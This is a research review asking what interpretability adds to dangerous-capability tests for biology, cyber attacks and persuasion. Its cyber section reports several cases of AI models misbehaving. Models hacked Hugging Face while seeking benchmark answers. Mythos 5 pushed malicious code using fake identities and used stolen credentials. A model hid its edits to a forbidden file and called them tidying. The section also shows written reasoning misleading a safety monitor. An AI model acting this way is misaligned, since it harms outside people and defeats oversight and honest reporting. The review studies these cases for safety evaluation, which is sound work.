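The mutation test supports both sides of the argument about interpretability. The output score was misleading, and a probe that took little compute corrected it. But a tester could also have found that the low score offered little protection by fine-tuning the model and repeating the original test, without looking at any activations. The developer of a model with public weights most needs to know whether fine-tuning can undo a low score.

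The probe found a signal before fine-tuning, and its score hardly changed afterwards, so at least some of the information was probably in the model from the start. Fine-tuning alone could not show this, because it exposed the model to the kind of data its developers had left out and may have taught the ability instead of uncovering it. However, the probe required laboratory measurements of what mutations do, while fine-tuning required only viral genomes.

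Finding out exactly what Evo 2 had learned would be harder. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, tested five methods that highlight the DNA letters behind a model's prediction. They applied them to three genomic models trained to predict where certain proteins attach to DNA. The average rank correlation between any two methods was below 0.4, and for two of the five proteins the highlighted regions almost never matched the known attachment sites. Zhou and colleagues also surveyed 3,575 papers that used such methods in genomics and found that 86% used only one, so most researchers would not have noticed a disagreement. None of the five methods is a probe, so these results do not cast doubt on the 0.159, but they suggest that a tester trying to explain why the probe worked might get several incompatible answers.

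### When is a probe already a capability?

Whether a model uses the information a probe can read matters much less for Evo 2, because the worrying task is itself a prediction. Someone who wants to rank variants of a virus needs a score for each one. Anyone with the weights and enough measurements can fit a probe to the model's activations. Together, the model and probe can predict those scores, even if Evo 2 would never have used the information by itself.

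It also matters less whether the performance comes mostly from the model or the probe, since an attacker would have both. It is more useful to ask how much better the attacker would do with Evo 2 than without it. Wei and colleagues intended the Llama control to measure this. ESM 2 is a tougher comparison, because it is also public and does about as well on mutations. If an attacker could use ESM 2 instead, releasing Evo 2 adds little on that task, even though a probe on Evo 2 works.

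A chatbot is different because most users see only its text. Publishing the weights would let them read its activations too, but a probe produces only a score, and users are likely to want a plan, an explanation, or help with a failed experiment. A probe could not write a protocol, though one that could tell good protocols from bad ones would help someone who already had many candidates.

Decodable knowledge therefore counts as a capability when potential attackers can read the activations, obtain the labels, and need only a prediction. A genome model with public weights may meet all three conditions. Developers of such a model have good reason to include probes in their standard tests, since an attacker could use them too.

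### Answers that a model ranks first and never gives

Language models can also hold factual knowledge that does not appear in their answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much. For each question they collected correct and incorrect answers, formed every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, and calculated

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs.

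K depends on the method used to score the answers. The external methods used only the model's output probabilities, such as its probability of producing an answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal method used a linear probe on the model's activations.

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus. Two of the candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", were correct. Four were wrong, including BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. This gives eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of producing them put three pairs in the right order (K = 0.375), and ranking them by asking the model to check each answer put five in the right order (K = 0.625). The probe ordered all eight correctly (K = 1).

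The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe beat the best external method for every model and every type of question. Its K was higher by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. By the same calculation as for the 300 failures, the model's chance of producing the correct answer on any one attempt was probably below 0.3%. A tester who looked only at the model's answers would have concluded that it did not know the correct one.

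In one sense the tester would have been right, because a user could extract very little of this knowledge. The models' default answers were correct 21.2% of the time. Accuracy rose to 23.7% when Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers and let the probe choose among them, and to 32.0% when they also added the correct answer to the list, which a user could do only if they already knew it.

The results are good evidence that internals can carry more information than outputs, but weaker evidence that dangerous-capability tests need interpretability. Gekhman and colleagues compared the probe with the outputs of unmodified models, so fine-tuning might have brought out the same answers. Their questions also had short answers that a grader could check against a database. Diagnosing a failed experiment is very different from knowing who wrote a book, and a tester would need the correct diagnosis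 in advance to see whether a probe ranked it first.

### Checking that filtered knowledge is gone

Developers can try to prevent a language model from learning dangerous facts, as Evo 2's developers did with viral genomes. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. The stricter of their two filters removed 8–9% of all documents. They tested the models with harmless public questions that cover related knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance on a fill-in version of this test and lost no noticeable ability in other subjects.

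The developers of Evo 2 had also seen a low score and concluded too much from it. O'Brien and colleagues went further and tried to restore the knowledge. They fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps, far more than attackers usually need to recover knowledge suppressed in a finished model. They also searched for changes to the activations that would make the models answer correctly.

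The filtered models resisted these attacks better than models with other safeguards in all cases but one. Altering the activations worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice version of the test, but not on the fill-in version. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack exploited general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions without recovering any biology knowledge.

The evidence that the knowledge was missing came from trying hard to restore it and then testing behaviour, without interpretability, as in OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier works arguing that a model's resistance to many kinds of tampering would be strong evidence that it lacks the mechanisms for a harmful behaviour. Interpretability could eventually explain why some models relearn so quickly and others do not, but O'Brien and colleagues say there is little research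 on this.

Their evidence has limits too. They admit that 10,000 steps is not very many, since an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training data, and note that the harmless questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to create. The models were also small, and the test questions covered only knowledge.

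Filtering seems to have worked better here than in Evo 2. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts that appear in only a small part of the training data. The effect of a mutation may depend partly on patterns that many genomes share, which Evo 2 could have learned from the genomes that remained. If so, removing a topic that follows general rules from the training data is weak evidence that a model hasn't learned it, and developers would have to test for the knowledge directly.

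A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still be dangerous if someone supplies that knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models used it well. A chatbot with a search tool could do the same with what it found online. So even if a perfect inspection of the model alone correctly showed that the knowledge was missing, the model could still help an attacker when it had a search tool. A behavioural test with the tool switched on would detect this.

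### What people achieve with a model

OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns how much a model helps people with basic training, and that depends on the people as well as the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The sample was small. Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tasks, and 47 others did the coding tasks, typically one each.

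The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. The knowledge was in the models' outputs, but it did not fully reach the users. A probe would have shown even less than the outputs did about what the novices could do, because the knowledge was lost after the model had produced its answer.

The uplift was much smaller in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the 153-participant trial that CSIS describes, in which novices spent eight weeks attempting tasks that stand in for the work of making a virus. Only 4 of the 77 participants with models completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Pooling the evidence from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models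 made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, although both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from results like these that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. A common explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing experiments. There is now evidence that shortcomings in the models were also partly responsible. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis for SecureBio and the research institute RAND, examines one task from the trial. Part of that task, choosing the right materials and method, required no hands-on skill.

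The original analysis counted 56 participants with models as requesting the correct materials, but many of them also requested wrong ones and used those instead. According to their notebooks, only 29 used the right materials with the right method in their final attempt, and 12 succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count. It could also have been lower than 41%, because the people who chose wrongly might have been worse at the laboratory work too.

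Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. They think future trials could find more uplift. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) also warn against relying on inexperience as a safeguard, since the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Part of what the 2025 models lacked was knowledge, which interpretability might measure. But Rodriguez and colleagues found the problem by reading conversations and notebooks, and they could check newer models by asking them the same questions.

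Good advice does not guarantee uplift either. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports a study in which 527 non-experts wrote attack plans on paper, some with a model and some without. In biology, experts rated the quality of the model's instructions as expert-level for 19% of the plans written with it. The study still found no material uplift in biology. It found material uplift only for radiological weapons, where the model no longer exceeded the limits after further safety training and better content filters.

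Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus, using either an early version of the company's AI model Beam or a competing model, Kimi K3. Reflection wanted to know what releasing Beam would add to the help already available. The results were not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

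Examining Beam's activations in more detail would not fill these gaps. Activations cannot show whether a novice will ask a useful question, notice a wrong answer, or keep an experiment free of contamination. At most they could show whether the model has knowledge to pass on, which testers can usually learn by questioning a version that does not refuse.

Trials with experts will be harder to run. In a 2026 post, the evaluation organisation METR points out that the laboratory trial addressed only one threat, a novice using AI to do laboratory work that would otherwise be beyond them. To test whether a model helps expert teams design something new, researchers would have to recruit those teams and decide what counts as success. Anyone building a probe for the same purpose would face a similar problem, because they would have to train it on designs already known to work.

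## What does looking inside add for cyber risk?

Testers can often watch a model carry out a cyber attack from start to finish, which they cannot do with a biological attack. The cyber attack takes place on computers, and a computer can check whether it worked. The claim that dangerous-capability tests need interpretability is therefore weakest in cybersecurity, at least when the tests find a dangerous capability.

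### A working exploit proves itself

An attacker must find a flaw in software and then write an exploit, which is code or input that takes advantage of it. Many tests supply the flaw and require only the exploit. In CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 flaws from real software, the model reads a description of a flaw and has to make the program crash. The crash counts only if the same attack fails to crash a repaired version of the program, which rules out most crashes caused by unrelated bugs. Another benchmark, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. It scores how many of 16 increasingly powerful abilities the model gains, ending with the ability to run any code.

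A model that gains all 16 can write such an exploit, and a probe that indicated the same would add nothing. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that tests can ever establish an upper limit on a model's ability, but they accept that a success like this proves the ability is present. They add that it is less clear how well a success in one setting carries over to another.

The best-known evidence of this kind concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model, without human direction, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The model could not have memorised these flaws, because nobody had published them.

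An outside review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Models had nearly reached the top score on the existing benchmarks, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering its partners up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so they were probably also searching much harder than before. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already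 scanned.

Epoch AI's evidence was all behavioural: test scores, counts of flaws and reports from companies that had tried the model. Interpretability would not obviously help with the question Epoch AI left open, which is how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws. Researchers could test that by giving it and an older model the same code and budget, and counting the flaws each one finds.

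The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. According to the journalist Tom Quinn, AISI could not determine whether the model could do meaningful damage to well-defended systems. Finding out would require testing it on a better-defended practice target, which is again a behavioural test.

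### When a low score is too low

A failure in a cyber test is much harder to interpret than a success. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on Cooling Tower, one of AISI's simulated networks, in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten. With so few attempts, Mythos Preview's true success rate could plausibly be from 7% to 65%. By the same calculation as for the 300 failures, a model that failed all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 26%.

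The benchmarks that Epoch AI combined also allow different numbers of attempts. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a task 5% of the time would look very different under the various rules:

| Attempts allowed | Example | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AISI's hacking challenges | 5% |
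| 8 | Anthropic's test on smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency) | 34% |
| 12 | OpenAI's hacking challenges | 46% |
| 16 | OpenAI's simulated networks | 56% |

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model can use on a task, and this limit also affects the results. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that raising the limit changes how capable a model appears, how difficult a task it can solve, and how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving. In another study, with the testing company Irregular, the institute concluded that evaluators need to set high token limits to understand what recent models can do in cybersecurity.

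For AISI's simulated networks, Epoch AI used only results from runs with 100 million tokens, except for GPT-4o, an older model that had a limit of 10 million tokens but stopped improving long before reaching it. Evaluators can check whether a model's score is still rising when the token budget runs out. If it is, the score understates the model's ability. If the score levelled off much earlier, more tokens will probably not help, although better tools still might.

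A probe might find relevant knowledge that the model has not used, but predicting the result of a long attack without running these expensive tests would be much harder. An agent that succeeds after 100 million tokens has usually tried many things and learned from how the target responded. Those responses are not in the model's activations when the attack begins, so a tester would have to predict how the model will react to information it does not yet have.

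Evidence that a model lacks a cyber capability may also go out of date quickly. AISI found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Even a sound finding that today's open models cannot carry out a particular attack might therefore be useful for only a few months.

### When a high score is too high

In a capture-the-flag challenge, producing the hidden text, or flag, doesn't prove that the model hacked the intended target to get it. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

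ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 real flaws, shows how this can distort a score. The test requires running arbitrary code, which its creators estimate is possible with only 60–70% of the flaws, or at most about 630 tasks. But *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never answered 198 of the tasks correctly, which implies that they had answered the other 700. The creators' estimate may be too low. Or OpenAI's version of the test may not have checked whether a model had exploited the intended flaw, in which case some of the 700 answers may have come from shortcuts.

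A model may also score well by recalling solutions from its training data, since many cyber benchmarks use old vulnerabilities or problems from past competitions.

Testers can deal with much of this by examining what the model did. They can run the exploit against a repaired copy of the program, or read the log to see where the flag came from. Inspecting activations might help distinguish a remembered solution from a new one, but testing the model on a flaw discovered after its training would be more direct.

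Cheating can also reveal more ability than the test was meant to measure. Some of the OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while looking for solutions to ExploitGym. The break-in was very good evidence that they could attack a real company, even though flags obtained this way would have been poor evidence that they could exploit the vulnerabilities in its tasks.

### Did the model know that its target was real?

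After the break-in, investigators also wanted to know why the models had done it. OpenAI's account describes reviews of the models' actions, outputs and chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes as it works), and does not mention interpretability. The written reasoning was unusually frank. One agent wrote that it was attacking an outside company and that this was arguably unauthorised, and some others declined to take part. When a model writes this down, investigators have less reason to look for the same information in its activations.

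Other cases were harder to interpret. Also in July, AISI ran 122 cyber tests on seven models with internet access deliberately switched on. In 10 of the runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Incident Report* says its analysis gave a "mixed picture" of whether the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5.

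Anthropic had found similar incidents in its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, described three of them. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. At first, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Its longer assessment, published in September, added a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

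In the most worrying of the four incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public site that supplies most add-on software for Python. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a real security company's database. Throughout, the model mostly described the internet as a simulation in its chain of thought.

Anthropic first compared this reasoning with the evidence the model had. It showed each result the model had received to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether the result came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in only 1% of its actions.

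Anthropic then edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. With stronger signs of a real network just before it committed to uploading the package, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it went ahead with the upload in about 45% of runs either way. It gave up the planned upload only when the results included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

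These experiments needed no access to activations. They support Anthropic's main finding, that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task. But they do not show whether, during the original run, the model had doubts that it left out of its chain of thought.

### What the activations added

Anthropic used two interpretability tools to look for such doubts. One, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a particular word, such as "perhaps". The other, a natural language autoencoder, turns an activation into a paragraph of English.

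When Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, the template lens found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in similar control text. The written text contained no such hedging. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions (19%) in which the model had explicitly called it simulated. For example, the model once wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the autoencoder described a real one.

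Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive on their own, and as only weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. This caution seems right because the gap of 3.4 percentage points is small and autoencoders of this kind can produce unfounded output. The 19% would also be easier to interpret alongside a figure from a run in which the environment really was simulated.

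The activations may also contain information that the model did not use. The fresh copies easily recognised signs of a real network, so the original run's activations may well have represented them too, but that would not show that the model had concluded its target was real. Anthropic's causal experiments changed the text the model read, not its activations, so they do not show whether the internal signal influenced what it did.

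Anthropic also looked for signs that the model was making excuses when it answered questions about its actions. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly suggested this in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. Some described the model as building a justification for continuing. But the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, so the autoencoder may only have been describing that text.

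The same method gave slightly better evidence for an unreleased research model, which had broken into a real system after its assigned target shut down. Anthropic asked the model whether it would continue if it knew its target was real. In 210 answers, it said it would not but then carried on with the task. The autoencoder gave a consistent sign of excuse-making in 10 of these answers, and Anthropic found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This comparison makes a false reading less likely, but 10 answers is a small sample.

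For a third model, Claude Opus 4.7, the written evidence was enough to answer the question. The model wrote that its target was a real website, but assumed that the test's organisers had authorised the attack. Adding a notice that access was forbidden reduced the share of runs in which it accessed the site from about 69% to 23%, and in most of those runs it only read information. A direct instruction from the operator reduced the share to zero.

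Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Although a chain of thought had already misled the company, it could check that reasoning by changing the evidence and running the model again. It had no comparable way to check most of the internal readings.

### Questions of ability and questions of intent

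Questions about capability include whether a model can find a flaw, exploit it or take over a network, even when the target is well defended. The answers do not depend on whether the model thought its target was real. For example, Mythos 5's package reached fifteen real systems regardless of whether the model thought they were real.

Testers can also study a model's propensity to attack systems that nobody asked it to attack by counting how often it does so in simulated networks. Anthropic built one such test, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

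It is hard to generalise from these numbers to real networks because, in every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better. The cause might be improved training, or the newer models might have recognised that they were being tested. A reliable internal measure of whether a model takes its surroundings to be real would help settle this. Anthropic's tools are a first attempt at such a measure, but are not yet reliable enough.

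However, knowing what a model believed may not be enough to predict what it will do. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in replications of the AISI incident, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The paper recommends treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that it is in one. A developer that follows this advice can act on a bad result without first determining what the model believed.

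Inspection is more useful when a model's explanation of its own behaviour is in doubt. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a case in which Mythos Preview added code that gave it permission to edit a file it was not supposed to change, then removed the traces and described this as innocent tidying. Anthropic's researchers found active internal representations of concealment and strategic manipulation. They also used a tool that translates activations into words, and its output described the tidying as an attempt to avoid detection. A careful reader of the log might have suspected this, but the activations provided evidence that did not depend on the model's explanation.

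Such evidence could help with monitoring, because a model's written reasoning can mislead the monitor as well. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the chain of thought persuaded it that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%. Removing it was the simplest remedy in this case and required no interpretability.

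These questions of intent matter more for some threats than for others. If a criminal directs a model to attack a hospital, the criminal supplies the intent, and the developer mainly has to know whether the model is capable of the attack and whether its safeguards would stop it. A company that lets a model work unsupervised for hours with access to real systems also has to know whether the model will respect the limits of its task. Better interpretability tools would be most valuable for cybersecurity in this second case, because the company may already know that the model is capable of serious harm.

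## What does looking inside add for persuasion?

A working exploit shows that a model can attack a computer, but an argument is persuasive only if it changes somebody's mind. How persuasive a model is therefore depends on people as well as on the model, so testers can't establish it by measuring the model alone. Biology has uplift trials for a similar reason, but testers there can measure a model's dangerous knowledge separately from what novices do with it. They can't make that separation for persuasion, because the capability is the change in people.

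A measurement of the model might still predict the size of that change, once researchers had checked the measurement against results from real people. Interpretability would help if the model's activations predicted the change better than its words do.

### How much models change people's minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model instructed to persuade them. Compared with a control group, the average effect was 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and prompt would move people by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36–42%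 of its effect remained.

A model's size mattered less than how people trained and prompted it:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| A reward model choosing each reply, in open models | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A reward model choosing each reply, in developers' finished models | 0.6 |
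| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

The reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a listener's mind most. With its help, an open model with 8 billion parameters rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. A tester who tried only the plain model would have underestimated what someone with modest resources could do with it. The researchers revealed the extra ability using data from human conversations, without looking at activations.

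AI models are also more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI was 4.6 points more persuasive than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points more persuasive than professional canvassers. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, while canvassers raised them by 7. However, AI's effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

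The average number of checkable factual claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. Another language model can count these claims from the text, so a probe would be worth using only if it predicted persuasion better than the count does. However, the count may not predict whether people act on what they hear. *AI out-persuades expert humans* cites evidence from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that conversations full of information are less effective at getting people to act politically.

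### The same model can have very different effects

The AI's advantage over the debaters depended on how fast it could write. It normally replied almost instantly with about 294 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to about 55 words every 92 seconds, roughly the debaters' pace, it did no better than coached debaters.

The setting matters even more. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday tasks. Some of the chatbots had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Other people used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

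Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote, these effects would amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points, although the 1-point effect is within the margin of error.

Part of the explanation is that four in ten people with the secretly persuasive chatbot never saw it mention basic income. The secret instructions raised the share of people who met at least one of the intended arguments by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the effect on them was about

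0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations,

which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words naming basic income in each secret conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

The chatbot ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. In a separate survey experiment, one open conversation with these models moved people by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. The models were the same in both settings, so even a tester who completely understood their weights would not have known from them how often basic income would come up or how long people would discuss it.

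Listeners also differ in how easily they are persuaded. Orchinik and Rand, in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), found that a warning before the conversation made people harder to persuade. To predict a model's effect on a population, a tester would therefore need to know something about what the model's users had already heard about AI.

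### What the persuasion probes detected

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, used probes to follow persuasion through a conversation. They trained three kinds of probe on the activations of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. The first detected whether the listener had agreed, the second identified the persuader's strategy as logic, emotion or credibility, and the third estimated five of the listener's personality traits.

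The strategy probe works like the film-review probe but has a separate list of weights for each strategy, so it produces three scores. The probe turns these into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all three results. Scores of 1 for logic, 0 for emotion and 2 for credibility become 24%, 9% and 67%.

The researchers trained the probes on about 100 examples of each class, all written by GPT-4o. They tested the probes on one set of conversations in which people tried to persuade other people to donate to charity, and another in which GPT models played both persuader and listener. Neither set contained a model persuading a person. Llama also only read the transcripts, so the probes show what a model represents while reading persuasive conversations, which may differ from what it represents while persuading someone.

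The researchers compared the probes with simply asking a model about the conversation:

| What the probe detected | Comparison with asking a model |
|---|---|
| Whether the listener agreed | Peaked at about the same accuracy, on about the same turns, as asking Llama |
| The persuader's strategy | Closer than Llama's own answers to those of GPT-4.1 Nano on most turns |
| The listener's personality | Better for extraversion, worse for conscientiousness and agreeableness |

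The strategy result is hard to interpret because there were no reliable labels to compare it with. When GPT-4 and a human labelled strategies in the charity conversations, their agreement scored only 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The first probe was most accurate in the middle of the charity conversations, where people usually said whether they would donate, and near the end of the artificial ones, where the listener usually gave in. It therefore seems to have detected decisions listeners had already stated. It also made mistakes a careful reader would avoid. In one failed attempt, it rated agreement as more likely when the two people exchanged friendly goodbyes. The researchers also used GPT-4.1 to write extra failed conversations for the tests, so differences between human and machine writing may have improved the probe's accuracy on the charity set.

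The clearest advantage of the probes was speed. Running them was much faster than prompting a model, especially when the researchers wanted a reading after every word. But this comparison assumes that the activations already exist, which is reasonable for a company monitoring its own chatbot, since the chatbot produces activations whenever it writes. An outside evaluator with only transcripts would first have to run them through an open model, as Jaipersaud and colleagues did, and would learn nothing about the internals of the chatbot that wrote them.

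Later work has studied models as the targets of persuasion. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) traces how persuasive text makes a model give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise get right, and finds the cause in a few attention heads. This finding could help developers make models harder to mislead, but the paper does not measure how well a model misleads people.

### Manipulation, lies and knowledge of the listener

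A probe that reliably recognised strategies could still help find manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by creating false urgency. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in conversations about public policy, investments and health supplements. They instructed one version of the model to use manipulative tactics, and gave another only a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive. A comparison group read cards that favoured one side.

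In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. On investments and health, the first, openly manipulative version did better on some measures. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. So even a perfect detector of manipulative tactics would measure only the model's propensity to manipulate, and testers would still need human participants to find out whether the tactics worked. Akbulut and colleagues counted the tactics by having a language model read the transcripts, so a probe would also have to detect them better than that method does.

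Probes could add more when a model says something false. A fact-checker can show that a claim is wrong, but often cannot tell whether the model made a mistake or represented the claim as false while making it. A reliable deception probe could help distinguish the two. Listeners' impressions are little help, since Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation in the 2026 experiments between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and listeners' sense that the persuader had lied. But the deception probes in the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game reacted to double negatives, so a tester would want to check a positive result before concluding that the model lied.

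We would also learn little about how persuasive a model is from knowing that it lies. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but persuasion did not significantly increase. In the most persuasive conditions, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. The evidence suggests that this inaccuracy was a side effect of making more claims rather than the reason those conditions were more persuasive.

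Probes might also reveal that a chatbot has inferred a user's politics or personality, which would matter for privacy and could be a sign of targeting. But giving models personal information made them only 0.4 points more persuasive, so finding such information in the activations would not show that a model was much more persuasive.

### What the companies' thresholds ask for

Companies disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the dangerous capabilities. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked it alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. Its Critical level for persuasion described content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a version without the category. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that many aspects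 of persuasion need a response from society but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. A policy researcher at RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

OpenAI has since partly reversed this. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. The definition includes influence operations and election interference. But OpenAI sets capability levels for the other three risks and none for manipulation, so a manipulation test has no threshold to compare a model against.

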